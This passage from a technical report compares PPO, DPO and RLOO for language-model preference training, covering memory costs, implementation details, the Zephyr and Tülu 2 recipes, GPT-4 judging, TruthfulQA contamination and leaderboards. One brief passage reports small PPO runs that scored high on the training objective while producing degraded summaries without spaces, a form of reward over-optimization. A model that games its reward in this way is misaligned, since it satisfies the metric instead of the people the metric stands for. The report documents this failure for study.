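| DPO with cached reference scores | policy 112 | none | 112 GB |

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results stored during each update. Activations take more memory as the batch size and the length of the answers increase.

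The setup in the last row is possible because neither the reference model nor the answers change during offline training. A developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, save two numbers per pair, and unload the model.

A separate value model accounts for 112 of the 126 GB of memory that PPO needs beyond ordinary DPO. According to *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, many successful recipes in industry used a separate value model, while Hugging Face's open training library TRL used a value head, a small extra output layer on the policy. With a value head, PPO needs only about 14 GB more than DPO. The claim that PPO doubles the memory therefore holds for a separate value model, but not for the value head that many open groups would have tried first.

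Developers split these totals across several graphics processors (GPUs), but PPO can still be a tight fit. Huang and colleagues used eight H100 GPUs, dividing the gradients and optimizer data among them but keeping a full copy of the weights on each. On the assumptions above, each GPU would hold 56 GB of weights for the four models and 24.5 GB of gradients and optimizer data, which fills an 80 GB H100 before any activations are stored. For their 6.9-billion-parameter PPO runs, they moved the reference and reward models to the computer's ordinary memory. DPO would need about 40 GB per GPU in the same arrangement.

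### Generating answers during training

DPO trains on existing answers, and a network can process all the tokens of an existing answer in a single pass. PPO trains on answers that the model must first generate, and each new token needs its own pass because it depends on the tokens before it. Generating a 53-token summary, the maximum length in the runs by Huang and colleagues, takes 53 sequential passes.

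Their PPO runs also used far more answers than their DPO runs. Each PPO run generated a million summaries, going through 116,722 Reddit posts more than eight times, while the DPO runs made one pass over 92,858 preference pairs. The summaries were short, and generation became a much larger part of the compute when later models produced long reasoning traces.

But a PPO run can be short. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for comparing methods that learn from preferences, reports that PPO reached its best performance after 40 to 80 steps, which took less than two hours on eight A100 GPUs. One pass of DPO took less than three hours on four. That is less than 16 GPU-hours for PPO and less than 12 for DPO, but because these are only upper limits, they don't show which method used less compute.

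The comparison favors PPO in two ways. The two hours cover only the steps up to the peak, and a full run in this setup had 390 steps, so a developer who didn't know when to stop would have spent about five times as long or more. PPO also needs a trained reward model before it can start. Even so, these timings don't support the idea that a group able to run DPO couldn't have managed a single PPO run. Repeated runs to find good settings would have taken much more compute.

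### Settings, missing code and failed runs

Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as complex and often unstable. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues wrote in *Back to Basics* (2024) that tuning PPO takes niche expertise. Both groups were proposing a replacement, so they had a reason to stress the problems. Lambert, whose team had just released a DPO model, also called PPO tricky to work with in *Do we need RL for RLHF?* (Interconnects, December 2023). He added that this was why nobody outside the large companies knew how good PPO could get.

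Rafailov and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for the instability. If every answer to an easy prompt scores about 5 and every answer to a hard one about −5, an update based directly on these scores depends more on which prompts are in the batch than on which answers are better. Subtracting a baseline, the expected score for that prompt, solves this. PPO gets the baseline from its value model, which is hard to train. DPO doesn't need to estimate the baseline because it cancels out of the loss.

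PPO has more settings than DPO. Huang and colleagues list 14 for PPO and five for DPO. The extra ones include two clipping limits, the weight of the value model's loss, the number of updates per batch and the randomness of the generated text. The *AlpacaFarm* developers tuned the KL coefficient separately for two sources of preferences and chose 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, so the value that suited one dataset was ten times too large or too small for the other.

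The settings were also only part of what a developer had to get right. Huang and colleagues describe more than 20 implementation details, many of which are easy to miss:

- Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be off. With dropout on, the same model gives a token a slightly different probability each time. PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities then differs from 1 before the model has changed at all, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.
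- The token that marks the end of an answer must differ from the one that pads short answers to a common length. Many programs used the same token for both. Since training ignores padding, the model never learns to stop.
- The reward model's score means something only at the end token, because that is the only place where its training applied. An answer that runs out of space before reaching an end token has no valid score, so the code assigns it −1.

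A program with dropout switched on or the wrong padding token runs without an error message, so the only symptom is a bad model. Published code was of limited help. OpenAI had not released the code for InstructGPT, so the *AlpacaFarm* developers started from its code for an older project. They found that the usual practice of normalizing advantages separately for each small batch made training unstable, so they normalized over all the answers from a PPO step instead. They also found that starting the value model from the reward model worked much better than starting it from the SFT model.

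Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. Their paper appeared more than three years after the original and ten months after the DPO paper, and they write that it was the first open reproduction of how the original results improve with model size. They chose summarization partly because short summaries are easier to judge than responses to general instructions.

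Their results are mixed evidence on whether PPO is unstable. They trained models of three sizes with four random seeds each, using the same learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO without tuning it. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. A group with the right code could therefore get good results from PPO without much tuning.

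However, two of the four runs with 1-billion-parameter models failed. The policy moved far from the SFT model and began to write summaries without spaces between words. GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human-written summaries less than 20 percent of the time. Yet both runs scored higher on the RLHF objective than the other two, so PPO had succeeded at optimizing it. The reward model was probably at fault, since reward models of this size agreed with GPT-3.5's choices only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 73 and 77 percent for the two larger sizes. The failures show that training was unreliable, but they are evidence about small models and a poor reward model as well as about PPO.

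DPO was easier to set up than PPO, with fewer settings to tune and fewer places to make a mistake. Lambert reports in Interconnects that the loss takes four to six lines of code in existing training software, and that his team's first DPO run with 70 billion parameters worked using settings copied from another model. But DPO is sensitive to its settings too. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO at many combinations of learning rate, β and number of epochs. A reward model scored the best version's answer above the SFT model's on 60.7 percent of prompts, but many of the DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model at all. The study, which also covered two related methods, took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

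### The DPO paper's own experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and other methods on three tasks.

In the first experiment, GPT-2-large, a model with under a billion parameters, was given the opening words of film reviews and had to continue them positively. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure how well each method solved the RLHF objective. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, turned them into preference pairs, and did 22 training runs with different methods and settings. DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance from the reference model. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly instead of learning a reward model from pairs.

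This is the paper's most controlled result, and it supports the claim that DPO optimizes the objective efficiently. However, the reward was simple, and the preference pairs came from the SFT model, so the data suited DPO.

The second task was to summarize Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO's summaries won about 61 percent of the time and PPO's about 57 percent, each at its best sampling temperature (which sets how random the text is). At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate dropped sharply, as low as that of GPT-J without either kind of training, while DPO's did not. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26 percent.

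GPT-4's preference between DPO and PPO summaries depended on the prompt. It chose DPO 54 percent of the time when the prompt included conciseness as a criterion and 47 percent when it did not. Human judges chose DPO 58 percent of the time, so Rafailov and colleagues reasonably used the first prompt for their main results. However, the other prompt would have reversed DPO's small lead.

The third task was to answer a single request from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. The researchers had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. They tried a publicly available one, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the Pythia base model. Instead, they had the model write 128 answers and a reward model pick the best, which they treated as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well as this method or better. The failed baseline illustrates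 the state of open PPO implementations in 2023, but without it the dialogue experiment didn't compare DPO with PPO.

All three tasks called for fairly short text, and none involved mathematics, programming or multi-turn conversation. The largest model had 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left larger ones to future work. They also left open whether DPO could use prompts without preference labels, as PPO does. The paper's results justified trying DPO on a larger model, but they couldn't show that it would match a well-tuned PPO run at that size.

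Huang and colleagues later tested one of the open questions, whether DPO's implied reward is as accurate as a separate reward model. They trained both on the same pairs in the same order. At all three model sizes and with all four seeds, the implied reward was worse at predicting which of two summaries people preferred. One explanation they suggest is that a reward model can change its score by adjusting its output layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to do the same.

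### Why large laboratories had less reason to leave PPO

PPO added little to the total computation used by a company that trained its own models from scratch. Ouyang and colleagues report that PPO training for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. SFT took 4.9, and pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. PPO therefore used about 12 times as much computation as SFT but less than 2 percent as much as pretraining. An open group that downloaded a pretrained model did no pretraining itself, so PPO could easily be the step that used the most computation.

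OpenAI also used reward and value models that were smaller than the policy. They had 6 billion parameters each, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. With the byte counts from the 7-billion-parameter example, the 175-billion-parameter policy and reference model would take 3,150 GB together, and the reward and value models would add only 108 GB, or about 3 percent. Using smaller models greatly reduced the memory problem, but the instability shows that experienced teams had trouble too.

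Large companies had the software and staff to run PPO, and replacing a working system takes work. In November 2023 Lambert hadn't heard of any commercial model trained with DPO, and he knew of at least one company that had tried it and found it didn't suit them. In December he wrote in Interconnects that, based on many conversations, the leading laboratories clearly kept reward-model training separate from policy training. This evidence is second-hand, and the companies published little. Saving compute could still matter to a large company, and Meta later gave it as one of its reasons for using DPO in Llama 3.

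Some smaller teams also got PPO-style training to work in 2023. Starling's developers, who were training a 7-billion-parameter chat model, reported strong results from online reinforcement learning once they had found good settings. A preliminary DPO experiment brought no significant improvement, possibly because their starting model had already been through another form of offline preference training. Lambert thought that data, tools and evaluation held open projects back more than the choice of optimizer did, and that the success of the first DPO models was partly chance.

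### REINFORCE and RLOO

DPO avoids PPO's complexity by removing reinforcement learning, but Ahmadian and colleagues, most of them at the company Cohere, proposed using a simpler form of reinforcement learning instead. PPO's designers had built it for problems such as simulated robots, where the policy starts random and a large update can ruin it. A language model after SFT already gives most of its probability to a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are less erratic and it needs less protection from them.

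Their experiments supported this. PPO uses the value model's estimates to reduce noise, at the risk of learning from wrong estimates. A setting called λ controls how much it relies on them. Rewards were highest at λ = 1, where PPO relies on the estimates least, and fell steadily as λ decreased. PPO's clipping was active less than 5 percent of the time on average, and switching it off did no harm.

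They replaced PPO with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that treats the whole answer as one action. It samples an answer, subtracts a baseline from the reward, and changes the answer's log-probability in proportion to the difference. The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one:

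$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i after subtracting the KL penalty. If one of four answers to the pencil question is right and earns 1, and the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1/3, ignoring the penalty. The RLOO advantage is the GRPO advantage without the division by the standard deviation, multiplied by k/(k − 1). The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that RLOO reduces the noise in the updates without keeping a value model in memory. In the 7-billion-parameter example, RLOO would need 140 GB, 14 GB more than DPO.

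Ahmadian and colleagues tested the methods on the two public datasets that Rafailov and colleagues had used. The table gives the percentage of each method's answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

| | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
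| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO won every comparison, but its margins varied widely. With four answers per prompt, it led DPO by 11 points on summaries and by only 2 in the Llama dialogue experiment. It led PPO by 32 points in that experiment, but the PPO model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. Something had probably gone wrong with the PPO run, so the result is weak evidence of how PPO performs at its best. It does lend some support to the complaint about tuning, since the team had experience in reinforcement learning.

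Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) reports that the company's RLOO implementation in TRL used about 50 to 70 percent less GPU memory than PPO, depending on model size. It ran twice as fast as PPO with 1-billion-parameter models and up to three times as fast with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Its answers did about as well as PPO's when GPT-4 judged them.

RLOO therefore met the objections to the value model and to many of PPO's settings. It still needed a reward model and still generated answers during training, several for each prompt. Developers later reduced the delay by running generation and training on separate machines. A chapter summary in a Manning textbook calls this crucial to modern systems, although the training code then has to correct for stale answers. RLOO arrived too late to affect the first wave of DPO models. Ahmadian and colleagues published their paper in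 February 2024 and Hugging Face released its version that June, by which time Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral were already in use.

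## The Zephyr, UltraFeedback and Tülu 2 recipe that others copied

In his course slides, Lambert attributes the months between the DPO paper and the first strong DPO models to the search for the right data and settings. Hugging Face ended that search with Zephyr-β, which it trained on a new preference dataset, UltraFeedback, at an unusually low learning rate. A month later, the Allen Institute for AI used nearly the same settings to train a model ten times as large, part of its Tülu 2 series. Both groups released their data, code and models, so anyone with a few GPUs could try the recipe.

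### UltraFeedback: answers from 17 models, scores from GPT-4

Open developers in 2023 had few general-purpose preference pairs to train on. Collecting enough of them from people cost on the order of millions of dollars, according to Interconnects. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected preferences from GPT-4 instead.

UltraFeedback contains 63,967 prompts from six public collections, including conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and questions designed to provoke false answers. Four models answered each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models such as Pythia-12B. The pool included several sizes of some model families so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers, and a model trained on the data couldn't treat style as a sign of quality. Each model was also told to follow a principle, such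 as honesty, which made the answers more varied.

GPT-4 then scored the nearly 256,000 answers. It rated the four answers to each prompt together, giving each one a score from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. In a separate pass, it critiqued each answer on its own and gave it an overall score. Comparing the four answers to each prompt yields 340,025 preference pairs.

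To check GPT-4's judgment, Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, some from the dataset and some from chat tests. Each student could choose either answer or call a tie, so random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60 percent of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55 to 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 therefore predicted a student's choices about as well as another student did, although agreement among the students was low.

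### How Hugging Face trained Zephyr

For *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, then the strongest open pretrained model of its size. For SFT they used UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5. A first model trained on all of it made capitalization errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization, filtered out these unhelpful replies, kept about 200,000 dialogues and trained on them for one pass.

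Tunstall and colleagues then turned the UltraFeedback scores into one pair per prompt. They used the answer with the highest mean score as the chosen answer and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected answer. If the four answers scored 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.0, the rejected answer was as likely to be the 4.0 as the 2.0. They picked at random instead of always using the worst answer because they wanted the pairs to be more varied and harder to tell apart.

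None of these answers came from the model being trained, so the data was off-policy from the first update. Rafailov and colleagues had handled such data by first running SFT on the chosen answers. Zephyr's final recipe skipped that step and went straight from SFT on UltraChat to DPO.

The table compares Zephyr's settings with those the Allen Institute later used, as reported in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

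| | Zephyr-β | Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters |
| SFT data | about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues | 326,154 examples from a mix of human and model-written sources |
| SFT epochs | 1 | 2 |
| SFT learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the largest model |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |
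| DPO learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DPO epochs | 3 | 3 |
| Pairs per update | 32 | 32 |
| Hardware and time | 16 A100 GPUs, typically 2 to 4 hours | 512-core TPU v3, about 7 days for the largest model |

### The low learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Zephyr's DPO rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, was 40 times lower than its SFT rate. In Interconnects, Lambert gives the usual default as 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 600 times higher than Zephyr's DPO rate, and recalls that the low rate confused many practitioners. In his 2024 lecture, he credits Zephyr with discovering these "weird low learning rates", which had by then become standard for DPO.

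The DPO loss may explain why such small steps help. With a single label per pair, β, which is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, can't do so alone, so the number and size of the updates also matter. Three epochs over about 64,000 pairs, at 32 pairs per update, come to about 6,000 updates, and a low learning rate keeps their combined effect small.

There is less direct evidence for the low learning rate than its popularity suggests. Ivison and colleagues write that DPO training needed the low rate to be stable and effective, but neither they nor Tunstall and colleagues published runs at higher rates. Lambert also suspected that something about UltraFeedback itself helped DPO. A later study by Ahrabian and colleagues included many unsuccessful runs, which at least confirms that poorly chosen settings could make a run fail.

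### Zephyr's scores and what each stage added

Hugging Face judged Zephyr mainly by two chat tests. MT-Bench asks 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades every reply from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 chooses between the model's answer and one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The released Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and won 90.6 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many parameters and was trained using RLHF on human preferences, scored 6.86 and 92.7 percent. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and 89.4 percent. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and programming, though the average scores only partly reflect this.

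Tunstall and colleagues also trained versions of the model with different stages left out or replaced:

| Training after Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, percent |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of DPO, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then three epochs of DPO (released model) | 7.34 | 90.6 |

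DPO had to come after SFT, because without SFT the model never properly learned the chat format. It could answer a question correctly and then keep printing the markers that separate speakers' turns.

The third row is the most informative about DPO. That model was trained to imitate the best UltraFeedback answers but never saw the rejected ones, and it scored lower than the model trained on neither. Exposure to good answers therefore can't explain Zephyr's improvement, at least under these settings. The improvement probably came from the comparison between chosen and rejected answers. The result is weaker evidence about the advice to run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, because Tunstall and colleagues tested that model without a DPO stage afterwards.

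One epoch of DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by only 0.4 points, less than the standard error of about 1.2 points on each win rate, though Tunstall and colleagues call the gain from DPO large on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval gain was clearer after three epochs. The MT-Bench score rose by 0.36 after one epoch, but this gain is uncertain too. If GPT-4's grades had a standard deviation of 2.5, for example, an average over 160 replies would have a standard error of about 0.2.

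Tunstall and colleagues tried different numbers of SFT and DPO epochs for Zephyr, and one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO gave the best MT-Bench score. This was surprising because the model had overfitted the preference pairs after one epoch of DPO. By then it ranked almost every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on held-out pairs was well below that, and a developer would normally have stopped training. With more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse. Others copied this number of epochs, but the evidence for it was weak. The scores ranged only from about 7.0 to 7.3, and Lambert, a co-author, later wrote that people often regard differences of this size as noise. He described picking the highest score and moving on as common practice in research laboratories.

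### Tülu 2 and the test at 70 billion parameters

Tunstall and colleagues had left open whether their method would work on much larger models. Ivison and colleagues tested this on three sizes of Llama 2, using Zephyr's DPO settings but a different SFT dataset and training software. They were surprised that the settings worked at every size. The largest model trained stably and scored higher on MT-Bench than any other open-weight model at the time.

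This was a better measurement of DPO than Zephyr's headline scores, because the Allen Institute published a wide range of results for each model before and after the DPO stage:

| Before → after DPO | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, percent | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
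| GSM8K (word problems) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| TydiQA (multilingual) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Toxic outputs, percent | 7.0 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |

AlpacaEval scores improved by 8.5 to 11.2 points, while results on most tests of knowledge and reasoning changed much less. Lambert reports that at 70 billion parameters, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by about 5 points in the first epoch, 4 in the second and very little in the third. His team chose the third-epoch version mostly on instinct, and had done only one full run at this size.

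The two tests that GPT-4 graded sometimes gave different results. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 11 points on AlpacaEval and nothing on MT-Bench. MT-Bench grades for mathematics and for programming fell after DPO at all three sizes. In the 13-billion-parameter model, mathematics fell from 3.75 to 2.95 and programming from 4.30 to 3.60. This doesn't prove a general decline, because each category has only ten questions with follow-ups and the checked tests in the table give a more mixed picture. But nothing in these results suggests that the recipe made models much better at problems with a right answer.

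The clearest loss was on TydiQA, in which a model reads a passage in one of several languages and answers a question about it. The largest model's score fell by 17.8 points, and its average over seven tests (all those in the table except MT-Bench) fell by 1.7 points. Without TydiQA, the average would have risen by about 1 point, entirely because of AlpacaEval.

Ivison and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data, which was mostly English in both stages, and suggest adding other languages. They didn't test this. Longer answers may also have contributed, because TydiQA scores an answer by its word overlap with a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score. DPO made the models' AlpacaEval answers 15, 37 and 40 percent longer, in order of model size, and the TydiQA losses grew in the same order. But three models are too few to confirm the link, and the length measurements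 come from a different test.

The AlpacaEval gains may also partly reflect longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to rate higher. Later versions of the test corrected for length. But length can't fully explain the high scores. Zephyr's answers were nearly twice as long as those of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model trained with DPO, yet its win rate was only slightly higher, at 86.3 percent compared with 85.1 percent.

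That figure for Zephyr is 4.3 points below the one Hugging Face published for the same model. AlpacaEval didn't specify which version of GPT-4 to use as the judge, so Ivison and colleagues chose one and used it for every model they scored. If a different judge or test setup can change a win rate by 4 points, small gaps between models from different papers are weak evidence that one model is better.

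### GPT-4 as teacher and judge

Zephyr was distilled from stronger models at both stages of training. GPT-3.5 generated the SFT dialogues, and GPT-4's ratings determined which answers counted as better. Tunstall and colleagues therefore called their method distilled DPO, and it required no human annotation.

GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and also graded the resulting models, so a higher score could mean that a model had become more helpful or only that it had learned GPT-4's preferences. Suppose GPT-4 gives higher grades to answers that open with a summary and end with a caveat. DPO on its preferences will teach a model to write that way, and the model's scores will rise even if people find its answers no more useful. Tunstall and colleagues said their study's main limitation was using GPT-4 as a judge, because it is known to favour models distilled from it and long answers that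 may be wrong. Lambert suggested counting this overlap as a form of test contamination that is hard to measure.

Cui and colleagues provide a partial check on a 13-billion-parameter model they had trained with UltraFeedback and PPO. GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and a panel of three people judged the model on the same 266 comparisons from three chat tests.

| Model's win rate, percent | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | People |
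|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9 | 95.1 | 78.5 |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1 | 59.6 | 68.1 |
| UltraChat | 61.0 | 73.5 | 46.3 |
| Average | 67.3 | 76.1 | 64.3 |

On average, GPT-4's scores were only 3 points higher than people's, which is some reassurance that training on its preferences also produced answers people liked. Claude's scores were higher still, although it played no part in the training data, so a bias in GPT-4 toward models trained on its output can't explain all of the inflation. On individual tests, GPT-4's scores differed from people's by 5 to 15 points in both directions, though some of that is chance because each test had fewer than 100 comparisons. The check also concerns a PPO model, and neither the Zephyr nor the Tülu 2 paper included a human evaluation.

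The usual chosen and rejected labels, based on GPT-4's scores, also mostly reward helpfulness rather than safety. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) describes a test in which three other scorers ranked 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's label 73.0 and 74.6 percent of the time, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2 percent of the time, slightly less than expected by chance. Developers who copied the dataset also copied its priority on helpfulness. Cui and colleagues had not deliberately included safety conversations, and Tunstall and colleagues said they had not considered safety.

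DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the rate of toxic outputs at all three Tülu 2 sizes on ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to draw out hateful text. Zephyr produced toxic text for 64 percent of the prompts, compared with 0.5 percent for the Tülu 2 model of the same size. Both models had learned from the same preference data, so the gap probably comes from earlier training stages. Lambert points to the filtering that had removed refusals from Zephyr's SFT dialogues.

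### Test questions in the training data

UltraFeedback also had a more ordinary contamination problem. The prompts Cui and colleagues used included every question from TruthfulQA, a test of about 800 questions that invite common misconceptions. They chose TruthfulQA partly because its reference answers make it easier for GPT-4 to judge honesty. Training on UltraFeedback therefore meant training on the test questions, with labels that may have drawn on the official answers.

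Cui and colleagues searched their prompts for 13-word sequences that matched the three chat tests they used, and removed 48 prompts. They didn't search other tests, and they advised users of the dataset to check their own. Tunstall and colleagues reported a TruthfulQA score of 57.4 for Zephyr, the highest in their table for a model of its size and well above Llama 2 Chat 70B's 44.9. Ivison and colleagues discovered the overlap with TruthfulQA a month later and left that test out whenever they compared models trained on UltraFeedback.

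It is unclear how much the overlap helped. Mistral's own instruction-following version of the same base model scored 56.3, so the effect on Zephyr may have been small. The MT-Bench and AlpacaEval results don't depend on these questions.

The Allen Institute and the data-annotation company Argilla later published versions of the preference data without the TruthfulQA prompts, but the original remained in circulation. In a Hugging Face post titled *TruthfulQA contamination*, a user called YodelJudo asked the developers of another model trained on the original whether they had filtered out the affected prompts and whether they would train a new version on one of the cleaned datasets.

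### What repeating the recipe showed

Argilla repeated the DPO stage to test the data. It started from Hugging Face's published SFT model, used the same settings and changed only the preference labels. While browsing UltraFeedback, its staff had noticed highly negative critiques next to answers with the maximum overall score of 10. They traced the problem to about 2,000 examples.

According to Argilla, Zephyr's pairs were based on UltraFeedback's overall scores, although the Zephyr paper describes using the mean of the scores for separate criteria. Argilla used that mean to build its own pairs, which changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. The resulting model, Notus, scored 7.30 on MT-Bench and 91.4 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 7.34 and 90.6 percent for Zephyr.

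A second team, using eight A100 GPUs, got nearly the same result from the published recipe. Replacing half of the chosen answers made surprisingly little difference. Many of the replacements may have been about as good as the originals, since the top two answers to a prompt are often close in quality. The tests may also have been too coarse to detect the effect of better labels. Or DPO may need only a reliable difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, which is the premise of delta learning, a later revision of the recipe.

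Zephyr, Notus and Tülu 2 together showed that DPO works with these settings on two families of base model, in two software implementations and at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. This was an advance for open developers, who had struggled to reproduce PPO results. It also made the settings a natural default, so developers had less reason to look for better ones.

None of the three projects trained a PPO model from the same starting point on the same pairs, so they couldn't show that DPO was the better method. The published scores of PPO models don't show which method was better either. Zephyr beat the 7-billion-parameter Xwin-LM, trained with PPO, by 7.34 to 6.19 on MT-Bench, but Xwin-LM used Llama 2 instead of the stronger Mistral model. At 70 billion parameters, where both Xwin-LM and Tülu 2 started from Llama 2, Xwin-LM scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval (95.8 percent to 95.1) and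 lower on MT-Bench (7.53 to 7.89). Xwin-LM's developers disclosed little about their data. Starling, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, higher than any of the DPO models, but it used a different preference dataset.

UltraFeedback had already improved a model through PPO before anyone used it for DPO. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and three other datasets, then ran PPO for 80 iterations on the 13-billion-parameter UltraLM. UltraLM's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 80.7 to 86.3 percent, and its average over three chat tests rose from 52.9 to 69.7 percent. Some of the gains credited to DPO in late 2023 therefore probably came from the data. Ivison and colleagues listed a comparison with PPO at scale as future work.

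## What leaderboards showed and how answer length distorted them

Zephyr and Tülu 2 gave open developers a DPO recipe that took little compute, and public leaderboards encouraged them to use it often. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models mainly by multiple-choice tests, while AlpacaEval ranked them by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers. DPO models reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, though leaked test questions raised some scores there. They also came close to the top of AlpacaEval, where long answers raised many scores.

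### The wave of DPO fine-tunes

Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to test published models under identical conditions, according to its June 2024 post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six tests: MMLU (knowledge), ARC (science questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), GSM8K (math word problems) and TruthfulQA. Only GSM8K required a written answer. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face evaluated more than 7,500 in about a year.

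When Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) wrote *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, nine of the top ten leaderboard models had used DPO. Many entries were also merges, which combine the weights of existing models without training, for instance by averaging them. Some entries had gone through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning and merging.

In January 2024, MoMo-72B, a DPO model from the company Moreh, took the lead with an average score of 78.55. In *New Leader!*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user wrote that the model did poorly in private reasoning tests, worse than a much smaller Mistral model, and suspected contamination. The developers replied that they had trained only on the three datasets they had listed, but neither side offered proof.

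Scores from before and after DPO show how much the method could add to such an average. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, a paper that proposes an alternative loss, ran the leaderboard's six tests on four starting models:

| Starting model | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat | 57.3 → 59.2 | 40.4 → 53.1 | 28.1 → 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 65.5 → 65.9 | 66.8 → 66.7 | 40.5 → 40.3 |
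| Llama 3 8B after SFT on UltraChat | 62.3 → 63.5 | 45.3 → 53.5 | 46.3 → 38.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.9 → 65.9 | 51.7 → 59.0 | 68.7 → 49.8 |

DPO changed the average score by −1.0 to +1.8 points, while the starting models differed by up to 9.6 points. The two larger gains came entirely from TruthfulQA, without which both averages would have fallen slightly.

### Contaminated tests and the 2024 redesign

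Questions from TruthfulQA had also leaked into UltraFeedback. Lambert, posting as natolambert, reported the leak on the leaderboard's forum in a thread titled *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. The reply was a request for a list of affected models and their sources, and a maintainer later closed the thread for inactivity.

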